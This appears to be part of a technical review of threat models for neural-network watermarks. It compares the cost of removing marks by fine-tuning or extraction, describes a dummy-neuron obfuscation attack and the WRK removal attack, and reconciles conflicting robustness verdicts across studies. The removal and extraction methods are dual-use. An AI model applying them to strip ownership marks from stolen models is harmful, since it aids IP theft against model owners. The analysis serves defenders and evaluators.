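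If removing a watermark always took 23 percent of the training cost, as transfer learning did on ImageNet, few thieves could afford to remove one from the largest language models. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. At 23 percent, removing the mark from a $300 million model would cost $69 million.

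Removing a watermark from a language model can take a much smaller share, however. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the pretraining of the Llama 3 models and about a billion for a typical set of specialised fine-tuning data. Training on a token takes about the same computation in either stage, so fine-tuning takes about 0.006 percent of the computation used for pretraining.

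Extraction takes much more computing power because the thief has to train a new model. The closest legitimate equivalent is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 3.7 × 10²³ operations. Distilling it into a model half that size, using 1.7 trillion tokens, took 2.0 × 10²² operations, or 5.4 percent as many.

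The original model also has to process those 1.7 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it, so this adds 1.7/15 × 1/3, or 3.8 percent, of the computing used for the original pretraining. The half-size copy therefore takes about 9 percent as much computing as the original pretraining. Training a full-size copy would take 1.7/15, or 11.3 percent, for a total of about 15 percent.

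The table applies these ratios to a model whose pretraining cost $100 million.

| What the thief does | Share of pretraining | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the stolen model on a billion tokens | 0.006% | $6,400 |
| Distils it into a model half the size | 9% | $9 million |
| Distils it into a model of the same size | 15% | $15 million |
| Trains a new model from scratch | 100% | $100 million |

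These prices cover only the computing and don't guarantee that the attack works. A billion tokens may not be enough to remove a mark and repair the damage, and a distilled copy may be worse than the original. But the first two rows differ so much that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. Even 100 times as much fine-tuning would cost only $640,000.

So Lukas and colleagues' view that computing doesn't deter thieves holds even for very expensive models if fine-tuning can remove the mark, but not if only extraction can. *SoK* would class both attacks as fast, although fine-tuning costs as much as a used car and extraction as much as a large office building. A threat model for a large language model should therefore state the budget as a share of the training cost, to show whether the theft is still worthwhile, and as a sum of money, to show who could afford it.

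Calendar time can matter more than either. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) describes a school mathematics model whose post-training took 13,109 GPU hours and cost $26,000. That is 68 days on the single eight-GPU server the paper describes. A thief who wants to launch a service next week has to rent more servers, though the total bill might stay about the same.

A cap set in dollars also allows the thief more computing each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grows by 49 percent a year. If that continues, $1 million will buy 3.3 times as much computing in 2029 as in 2026. Copies of a model released today keep the same mark for as long as they circulate, so the owner should plan for the computing a thief could buy in the last year the mark has to work.

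### Removal without any training

A thief can defeat some watermarks stored inside the network however little computing power they have. Yan and colleagues' dummy-neuron attack needs only the stolen weights, with no training or data.

A dummy neuron is one that the thief can add without changing any of the model's outputs. The simplest kind has weights of zero. A less obvious kind comes in groups whose contributions to the next layer cancel. For example, the thief can add three neurons with identical incoming weights, so that they always produce the same signal, and give them outgoing weights of 3, 1 and −4. The thief can also split an existing neuron with an outgoing weight of 6 into two copies with outgoing weights of 2 and 4. Finally, the thief shuffles the neurons and rescales their weights in ways that also leave the outputs unchanged, which makes the additions harder to find.

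Adding one neuron to the layer before the watermarked one is enough to stop the owner's check from running. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the owner multiplies a list of 576 averaged weights by a secret table with 576 columns. With 3 by 3 filters, the extra neuron makes the list nine numbers longer, so it can no longer be multiplied by the table.

Yan and colleagues tested nine published schemes, and the checks for eight of them could not run on the altered models. To help the owner, they added a repair step that discards the neurons with the smallest weights until the sizes fit again. Even then, adding fewer than 5 percent dummy neurons was enough in most cases to push the error rate past the threshold for removal. The exception was a scheme that writes its message into the pattern of deleted connections, which Yan and colleagues judge to be robust once its check can handle the change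 in size. The attack does not work against a trigger set, because the altered models give the same answers as before.

Whether the owner can undo the attack depends on what the owner knows and has kept. Yan and colleagues considered three cases:

- An owner who knows only that dummy neurons exist can search for unusual ones. This finds neurons with zero weights fairly well, but split neurons look much like the rest.
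- An owner who knows the attack in detail can merge neurons whose incoming weights are proportional to each other and delete those that contribute nothing. This removed all the dummy neurons, but the owner still could not read the mark in any of the nine schemes, because the thief had also changed the scale of the remaining weights.
- An owner who also has the original marked model can compare the two, restore the order and scale of the neurons, and recover the mark.

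*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a working procedure for the last case. The procedure sends test inputs through the suspect model and records how strongly each neuron responds. Neurons whose responses are always proportional probably come from the same original neuron, so the procedure merges them and adjusts every later layer that uses their outputs. Yan and colleagues' simpler method didn't handle networks whose layers branch and rejoin, as most modern networks do.

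The procedure restored all nine schemes on four types of network against five versions of the attack, usually in around ten seconds. It did not change the structure of marked models that had not been attacked, so an owner can safely run it before every check. The tests used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only attacks that leave the model's outputs unchanged. A thief who adds dummy neurons and then briefly fine-tunes the model might disturb the proportions the procedure looks for.

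Jiang, Yu and colleagues write that they don't need the original model, but their results support this only for removing the dummy neurons. To count a mark as restored, they matched the repaired weights to those of the original marked model. Without that step, the scores they report stayed near chance for eight of the nine schemes. On one network, for example, 57.0 percent of the bits in Uchida and colleagues' mark were correct after the attack and 57.8 percent after the repair. Only RIGA's mark recovered without the original, to about 90 percent or more. The results in this reply therefore agree with Yan and colleagues about an owner who has no original to compare.

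Most owners keep a copy of their own model, and an owner who can match a suspect's weights to that copy neuron by neuron already has better evidence of copying than 256 matching bits. The watermark then mainly helps to establish which party had the model first, which a timestamped hash of the weights could also do.

### Models that other people have trained

A limit on the thief's computing power means little unless the threat model also states which trained models the thief can start from, because a pretrained network spares the thief computation that someone else has already done. Pretrained networks reduced the computing needed for transfer learning on ImageNet, and Lukas and colleagues note that several websites give such networks away.

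Better public networks also reduce the amount of data a thief needs to remove a watermark. *SoK* cites research in which networks pretrained on up to 300 million images learned ImageNet from as few as ten examples per class, or 10,000 images in total. The paper's own extraction attacks needed 500,000. Once a public network is good enough, a thief with a few labelled images can use it to build a rival model and has no reason to steal one.

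The thief in Nasery and colleagues' threat model has no other model as good as the stolen one. This assumption excludes an obvious attack, in which the thief passes every answer through a second model that rewords it, because they argue that rewording well takes a model of equal quality.

This argument seems too strong, because rewording an answer is easier than finding it. A model that can't solve a hard mathematics problem may still restate a correct solution. The attack also has the drawbacks that a second model of similar size roughly doubles the computation needed for each answer, and that a faithful rewording would keep a secret response that consists of one rare name. A somewhat weaker model could well be good enough against marks that rely on exact wording or on the frequency of word pairs.

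A thief can also start extraction from a weaker model. The Apertus developers trained their smaller models on 1.7 trillion tokens. A thief who trains a good public model on the stolen model's answers might need only a small fraction of that, because the public model's original training already covered most of what the answers contain. It is uncertain how much of the stolen model's advantage would carry over.

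*Confucius3-Math* warns that distilling from a stronger model is more complicated than it looks. The developer has to pay for the stronger model's answers or run that model on separate hardware. If the stronger model corrects the weaker one's own attempts during training, the developer also needs constant access to the stronger model's weights. A thief who can only send queries therefore can't use this method, while one who holds the weights has to pay only for the extra server.

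### How far behind the public models are

Whether a thief can find a model of equal quality depends on how close open-weight models, which anyone can download, come to the best closed ones. Recent estimates of the gap range from three to ten months:

| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | time to reach earlier frontier scores | 93 days for the best model |
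| Epoch AI, May 2026 | an index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | cybersecurity skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The most recent figure for how far open-weight models lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Another recent open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI compares the average gap in the first months of 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* shows that the lag can be longer in a particular field.

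The last two rows of the table suggest that the shorter estimates understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a thief would get.

In ordinary conversation, the best open models are only slightly worse than the best closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open one by 49 points, up from 7 in August 2024. Under the usual formula for such ratings, 1/(1 + 10^(−49/400)), people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57 percent of the time, so many customers of a cheap chatbot might not notice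 the difference.

Nasery and colleagues' assumption is therefore true when a thief steals one of the best closed models, but only for some months after its release. It was never true for a general-purpose model that was no better than the open ones when it came out. It may remain true for years if the model is specialised, like the hospital's diagnostic model, because the public has no training data like the hospital's scans. These comparisons cover only released models, so a thief who steals an unreleased one could have a longer lead.

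A threat model could instead make an assumption the owner can check, such as that the thief has every model publicly available on a given date. The owner would then test the mark against rewording and extraction with the best of those models, and repeat the tests when a much better one appears.

### Which assumptions fit which thieves

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks attackers in five classes, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. The third class includes criminal syndicates and insiders. The ranking reflects attackers' ability to obtain the weights, not their ability to remove a watermark from them. Some thieves need no skill to obtain the weights, because the owner has given them the file.

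| Thief | What they start with | Computing power | Other models | How the owner can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee who redistributes the model | one marked copy | enough for fine-tuning | public models, perhaps another licensee's copy | weights if the copy is public, otherwise queries |
| Insider at the owner's company | the weights and probably the scheme | little of their own | perhaps the unmarked base model | depends on who receives the copy |
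| Hosting company | the weights and every query | plenty | public models | queries only |
| State | whatever it can steal | plenty | public models and its own | probably not at all |

Qiu and colleagues designed their SEW watermark for models that anyone can download without negotiating with the owner. The licence restricts how the model is used and must accompany every copy. The thief they assume breaks the licence by publishing a modified copy or by running a closed service on it. This thief has all the weights and can use any public model. The licence may mention the watermark, so the owner should assume that the thief knows about it.

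Nasery and colleagues report that Llama3-V, released in 2024, was derived from another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit. Members of the public exposed this by comparing the two models' answers to a few well-chosen queries, and the developers eventually withdrew Llama3-V. An owner who worries mainly about people taking credit for someone else's work, as happened here, can assume a thief with little computing power and no plan for removing marks.

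In the other case, an anonymous user published a language model called miqu-1-70b in 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It was a proprietary model that its developer, Mistral, had shared privately with early customers, and Mistral attributed the leak to a customer's employee. Such an employee has the weights but probably not the watermarking scheme, the key or the unmarked base model. An insider at the developer could have all of these, and a threat model that assumes the base model is secret does not cover that person.

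The leaker's own resources hardly mattered once the file was public, because anyone could download it, including companies with far more computing power and expertise than one employee. For a model that might leak like this, the threat model should describe the most capable person or company likely to download it. If the owner only wants to know which customer leaked the file, the mark only needs to survive in the first published copy.

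These two exposed copies are weak evidence that real thieves make little effort. People learn of a theft only when someone recognises the copy, so thieves who successfully disguise a model don't appear in the record.

A company that hosts other developers' models for paying customers fits Nasery and colleagues' threat model almost exactly. It has idle processors at night, so it makes little sense to assume that its computing power is limited, and the cost of fine-tuning is trivial. Costs that recur with every answer matter more, since they reduce its profit for as long as the service runs. The company could also lose its reputation and contracts, so it may not want to risk an attack that works only most of the time.

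A state has enough computing power for any of the attacks described here, but it may not need them. It would probably run the stolen model on its own machines, where the owner can neither send queries nor inspect the weights, so even a perfect mark would provide no evidence. If the state passes the model to a domestic company that sells access abroad, the owner can query it and the mark becomes useful again. That company would, however, have the state's computing power behind it and little reason to fear a lawsuit.

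## How verdicts on the same scheme change with the assumptions

Researchers have repeatedly tested the running example's watermark, 100 abstract images with random labels. Adi and colleagues, who designed it, concluded that it survives a well-equipped thief. Others later concluded that a thief can remove it. Their different assumptions about the thief could explain the disagreement, but they also used different attacks, networks and thresholds for the number of matches the owner needs.

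### Four verdicts on the abstract images

The table compares four studies of this mark on CIFAR-10.

| Study | Does the thief know the scheme? | Thief's data | Computing | Accuracy loss allowed | Recall the owner needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | yes, but the attacks make no use of it | as many labelled images as the owner | as many passes as the original training | no figure | nearly 100% | survives if embedded from the start of training |
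| Shafieinejad and colleagues | not needed for removal | 25,000 unlabelled images | no limit | no figure | more than chance (10%) | removed |
| Lee and colleagues | tested both | 5,000 labelled images, plus CIFAR-100 pictures | ten passes of fine-tuning | 5 points | 80% | removed |
| *SoK* | yes | about 16,700 images, or 50,000 unlabelled ones for extraction | no limit | 5 points | 15.04% | removed |

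Adi and colleagues' thief, in the first row, had the most labelled data and was the only one to fail. Shafieinejad and colleagues' thief had half as many images and no true labels, and its attack using the stolen weights took less than a third of the time spent training the marked model. Adi and colleagues' thief could have run the same attack, so a lack of data or computing power can't explain its failure.

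Differences in the attack better explain why the verdicts differ. Chen and colleagues showed that Adi and colleagues had fine-tuned at too low a learning rate to remove the mark. Shafieinejad and colleagues removed it by penalising large weights in every layer and then repairing the model by training it on its own answers.

They decided when to stop their attack by watching the trigger-set recall, which a real thief, lacking the triggers, could not measure. Lukas and colleagues later applied the penalty for a fixed number of passes instead, and still removed the watermark on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

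But the mark in that test was probably easier to remove, because Lukas and colleagues added it to an already trained classifier. Adi and colleagues had found that marks added this way were weaker than those made by training on the triggers from the start. On CIFAR-100, recall for a mark added later fell sharply when the thief reset the last layer and retrained the whole network. The result in *SoK* is therefore weaker evidence against the version that Adi and colleagues recommend. The timing of the mark matters less for extraction, since the thief's new network doesn't inherit the old weights.

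### How many matches count as proof

A different threshold can also change the verdict, even when the thief, the attack and the resulting model stay the same. The next table applies three thresholds to published results for the abstract-image mark on CIFAR-10 models. The first is the *SoK* threshold, rounded up to a whole number of matches out of 100. The second keeps false alarms below 0.1 percent with 100 triggers, and the third is the one Lee and colleagues use to count successful attacks.

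| Attack | Recall left | If the owner needs 16% | If the owner needs 21% | If the owner needs 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues, retraining for another dataset | 72% | survives | survives | removed |
| Lee and colleagues, scheme-blind fine-tuning | 60% | survives | survives | removed |
| Lee and colleagues, scheme-aware fine-tuning | 54% | survives | survives | removed |
| Lee and colleagues, scheme-blind extraction | 24% | survives | survives | removed |
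| Shafieinejad and colleagues, extraction | 20% | survives | removed | removed |

The fine-tuning and extraction attacks that Lee and colleagues count as successes against this mark would all fail under the threshold in *SoK*. The extraction result in the last row is the hardest to judge. Shafieinejad and colleagues present it as a removal, although 20 percent is twice the chance level they were aiming for. The owner could still prove theft if a court accepts a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but not if it insists on 0.1 percent.

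Adi and colleagues don't apply a single standard either. Their formal check requires nearly every trigger to match, so the 72 percent in the first row would count as a removal, yet they write that the trigger set still has a strong presence in that model. They also call a recall of 24 percent significant after adapting a marked ImageNet classifier to CIFAR-10. Both judgements are statistically right, and the formal check is too strict. The ImageNet model had 1,000 classes, so an unmarked one would match about one label in a thousand, and 24 matches out of 100 are overwhelming evidence.

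In both tests the owner also needed more than the usual query access. The thief had replaced the model's last layer to suit the new task, so Adi and colleagues put the original back before they counted matches.

Across the 55 models in Lee and colleagues' study, the recall threshold mattered more than the thief's knowledge of the watermarking scheme. When the thief didn't know the scheme, fine-tuning defeated the watermark in 19 models if the owner needed 10 percent recall and in 36 if the owner needed 80 percent. For extraction without that knowledge, the number rose from 16 to 26. At the 80 percent threshold, knowing the scheme raised the fine-tuning count by only three, to 39.

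Both ends of that range are poor thresholds for the running example. A threshold of 10 percent is the chance level and would flag more than half of all honest classifiers, while one of 80 percent would reject good evidence. With 100 classes, however, 10 matches out of 100 would be convincing, because chance gives only one. A fixed percentage therefore sets a different standard of proof for each dataset.

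Lukas and colleagues avoid this by measuring unmarked models for each scheme and dataset, but they fit a bell curve to the number of matches, which works poorly when that number is nearly always zero. For the abstract images on ImageNet, their method gives a threshold of 0.66 percent, which a single match out of 100 exceeds. They intended a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but if each label has a one in 1,000 chance of matching, an unmarked model will match at least one of the 100 labels about 9.5 percent of the time.

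### When the dataset changes the thief

Lee and colleagues ran nine attacks against the abstract-image mark, including two that try to claim the model rather than hide its origin. All nine succeeded on MNIST, six on GTSRB and five on CIFAR-10, but none succeeded on TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100, so a test on CIFAR-100 alone would have made the mark look robust.

On CIFAR-100, extraction reduced recall to 2 percent, close to the 1 percent expected by chance. The attack counted as a failure because the copy lost more than five points of accuracy, not because the mark resisted better. Lee and colleagues observe that removal attacks tend to damage accuracy more when a dataset has more classes.

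The amount of data the thief has may also explain the different verdicts. Lee and colleagues always gave the thief half of the test images, or 500 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 50 on CIFAR-100. Shafieinejad and colleagues' thief sent the marked model 50,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 images, or 500 per class. That copy lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, and its recall was 1 percent. Here the extra data probably did reverse the verdict, by keeping the copy useful rather than by weakening the mark.

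The comparison isn't perfect, because the two studies used different networks and Shafieinejad and colleagues changed their assumption about the thief's data between datasets. They kept the owner's and thief's images separate on CIFAR-10, but let the thief query with the owner's training images on CIFAR-100, because splitting that dataset had lowered accuracy by 10 percent.

### The entangled watermark

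Jia and colleagues published the entangled watermark in 2021 as a defence against extraction. A copy made by extraction often lacks the original model's trigger-set watermark, because the original handles the triggers separately from its ordinary task. In the entangled scheme, the owner adds a small pattern, such as a square, to photographs of one class and labels them as a similar class. An extra term in the training loss mixes the model's internal responses to these triggers with its responses to ordinary photographs, so a copy that learns the task should also learn the trigger behaviour.

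According to Lukas and colleagues, the scheme's designers claim it is robust to every removal attack. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) retested the scheme in *Class-feature Watermark* before proposing their own. The table gives the assumptions behind the three verdicts on CIFAR-10.

| Study | Does the thief know the scheme? | Thief's data | Computing | Accuracy loss allowed | Recall the owner needs | Verdict |
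|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | yes | about 16,700 images, or 50,000 unlabelled ones for extraction | no limit | 5 points | 5.18% | survives extraction into a fresh copy of the same network, falls to transfer learning |
| Lee and colleagues | tested both | 5,000 labelled images, plus CIFAR-100 pictures | ten passes of fine-tuning | 5 points | 80% | fails before any attack |
| Xiao and colleagues | knows the general type | 25,000 queries, then 5% of the task's data with labels | no figure | no figure | compared with unmarked models (17.53%) | survives extraction, falls to a new removal attack |

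The ImageNet results in *SoK* show the clearest effect of a thief's resources. The mark survived every attack that modified the stolen weights, as well as extraction into fresh networks of two different designs. It did not survive transfer learning, which starts from a public pretrained network. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the mark sits in the model's low-level features, such as its detectors for edges and textures. A thief with a pretrained network already has such features and doesn't need to copy them.

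An owner could therefore have called the mark robust on ImageNet by assuming that the thief has no public network, though Lukas and colleagues did not try some slower kinds of extraction there once a faster one had worked. The same assumption would not have helped on CIFAR-10, where extraction into a network of a different design and penalising large weights each removed the mark.

The verdict also depends on how much accuracy the thief is assumed to be willing to lose. Removing the entangled watermark on ImageNet lowered the stolen model's accuracy by about three points, more than removing any other scheme in the study. If the limit had been two points instead of five, it would have been the only one of the 11 schemes to survive on that dataset.

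Lee and colleagues' results for this scheme are harder to interpret, because the mark was weak from the start. Before any attack, the marked models recognised only 15.54 percent of their triggers on CIFAR-10, 60.94 percent on TinyImageNet and 62.76 percent on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues ran the designers' own code and say that these levels agree with the published ones. All three models are counted among the 36 that fine-tuning "broke" at the 80 percent threshold, although they were already below it before the attack. On CIFAR-10, trigger recall was higher after scheme-blind extraction, at 52.02 percent.

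Xiao and colleagues started from a much stronger version of the mark, with 99.88 percent recall on CIFAR-10. Recall stayed above 99 percent after two kinds of extraction. One copy was 2.8 points less accurate than the marked model and the other was 8.2 points less accurate, so only the first would satisfy a five-point limit on accuracy loss.

They then considered what a thief can do after extracting a copy. The thief holds the copy's weights, and can attack them as if the file had been stolen. A threat model that ends with extraction leaves this step out. The researchers' attack, WRK, exploits a weakness of marks made from altered photographs, which is that the model has to draw a boundary between each ordinary photograph and its altered version. The thief strongly distorts some of their own labelled images in the direction that most confuses the model, gives them random labels, and fine-tunes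 the model on them together with undistorted images. This scrambles the regions where triggers are likely to lie. The thief also resets the last layer and pushes it away from its old values.

On the marked model itself, WRK cut recall by 91.25 percent and accuracy by only 0.54 points. Xiao and colleagues write that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled marks. Four of them left recall above 95 percent, but one older attack, BTI-DBF, reduced it to 12.65 percent while lowering accuracy by 1.8 points. That recall is below the 17.53 percent the researchers measured for unmarked models, so by their own standard WRK was not the first attack to succeed.

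These numbers don't transfer between studies. WRK left a recall of about 9 percent, which is above the 5.18 percent threshold in *SoK*, so the owner would still win there. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, that is only half of what an innocent model scores, and their innocent models score higher than Lee and colleagues' marked model. Lukas and colleagues used a different network from the other two groups, and the trigger patterns and pairs of classes probably differed in all three studies. A threshold measured for one version of the entangled mark is therefore a poor guide to another.

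Xiao and colleagues cite *SoK* as earlier work showing that extraction could strip watermarks, and the entangled mark as evidence that newer ones survive it. Yet the entangled mark is one of the 11 that Lukas and colleagues removed in *SoK*. The two sets of experiments are compatible because the successful attack on ImageNet depended on a public pretrained network, and Xiao and colleagues' main paper does not mention giving the thief one.

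### How often papers leave the thief undefined

For seven of the 11 schemes in *SoK*, the original papers don't say whether their claim of robustness covers extraction. Adi and colleagues limit the thief's running time, and the papers on the other three schemes claim robustness against any removal attack. At least six of the seven schemes lose their mark on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the thief extracts the model by training a fresh network on its answers. This would refute the original claims only if they were meant to cover extraction. Lukas and colleagues also found that many papers give no method for setting the decision threshold, so there is no agreed point at which an attack has succeeded.

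The designers' own tests were also limited. Lee and colleagues list six kinds of attack on trigger-set marks, four that hide the owner's mark and two that support a false claim by the thief. Ten of the 11 original papers tested at most three of the six, and one of those ten tested none. The paper on the entangled mark tested five and was the only one to test extraction. Eight papers tested fine-tuning and eight tested pruning. The designers ran 28 of the 66 possible combinations of scheme and attack. All six attacks already existed when each scheme appeared, so timing doesn't explain the missing tests.

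### A disclosure form

Both groups recommend what authors should report. Lukas and colleagues ask for the amount of data and true labels, the method behind the threshold, the settings of each attack, and running times relative to training from scratch. They also ask for accuracy by class, because embedding some marks can make a model lose all accuracy on one class. On ImageNet this lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percent, which is easy to miss. Lee and colleagues ask authors to test every known attack, including versions that use knowledge of the scheme, to search carefully for effective settings, and to use varied datasets.

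Most of this fits on a short form. The entangled mark and the CIFAR-100 tests show that the form must also include the thief's access to other trained models and any overlap between the thief's data and the owner's. Xiao and colleagues' class-feature watermark is a good test case because its evaluation is more thorough than most. The owner collects pictures from outside the model's task (250 for CIFAR-10) and trains the model to put them all in one class. None of these triggers is an altered version of an ordinary photograph, so WRK has no boundary of that kind to disrupt.

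The answers below come from the main paper, and Xiao and colleagues give further settings and attacks in appendices.

| Item | Class-feature watermark |
|---|---|
| Access to the marked model | queries, or the weights through an illegal download |
| Knowledge that a mark exists | implied, since the thief tries to remove it |
| Knowledge of the scheme | not stated |
| Knowledge of the key | none of the trigger pictures |
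| Data for extraction | 25,000 queries for CIFAR-10 in the tests of older marks |
| Data for removal | 5% of the task's data for CIFAR-10, with labels |
| Overlap with the owner's data | not stated |
| Computing power and running time of attacks | not stated |
| Other trained models | not stated |
| Accuracy loss allowed | not stated; copies lost up to 9.85 points |
| Decision threshold | no figure; unmarked models score 6.67 to 15.39% |
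| Attacks | two kinds of extraction, each also followed by WRK |
| Datasets | three of images, one of text and one of speech |
| Accuracy by class | not stated |

After extraction and WRK, the ten copies in the main results scored between 64.67 and 88.72 percent, although the abstract gives a minimum of 70.15 percent. Without a stated threshold and accuracy limit, a reader can draw opposite conclusions from these scores. Seven of the copies stayed within five points of the marked model's accuracy, and five of those seven scored below 80 percent, so Lee and colleagues would count the watermark as broken in those five. But every copy scored far above the unmarked models, so with a threshold measured as in *SoK*, the owner's claim would probably succeed for all ten.

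The form also needs an entry for the score. In one test, WRK reduced ordinary recall from 100 to 19.60 percent, although the model's internal responses to the triggers stayed close together. Xiao and colleagues therefore count the triggers classified into either the class the owner chose or a second class, which many triggers fall into after an attack and which they describe as predictable. An owner who can choose the second class after seeing the suspect model's answers is more likely to accuse an honest competitor, so the form should record when the owner must choose it.

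The entry for other trained models is empty, which leaves open the attack that removed the entangled mark on ImageNet. The empty entry for knowledge of the scheme is at least as serious, because Xiao and colleagues designed WRK for marks made of altered photographs, which this scheme deliberately avoids. A thief who has read their paper could collect unrelated pictures, see which of them the copy puts in the same class, and retrain it to put them in different classes, much as Lee and colleagues' thief did with imitation triggers.
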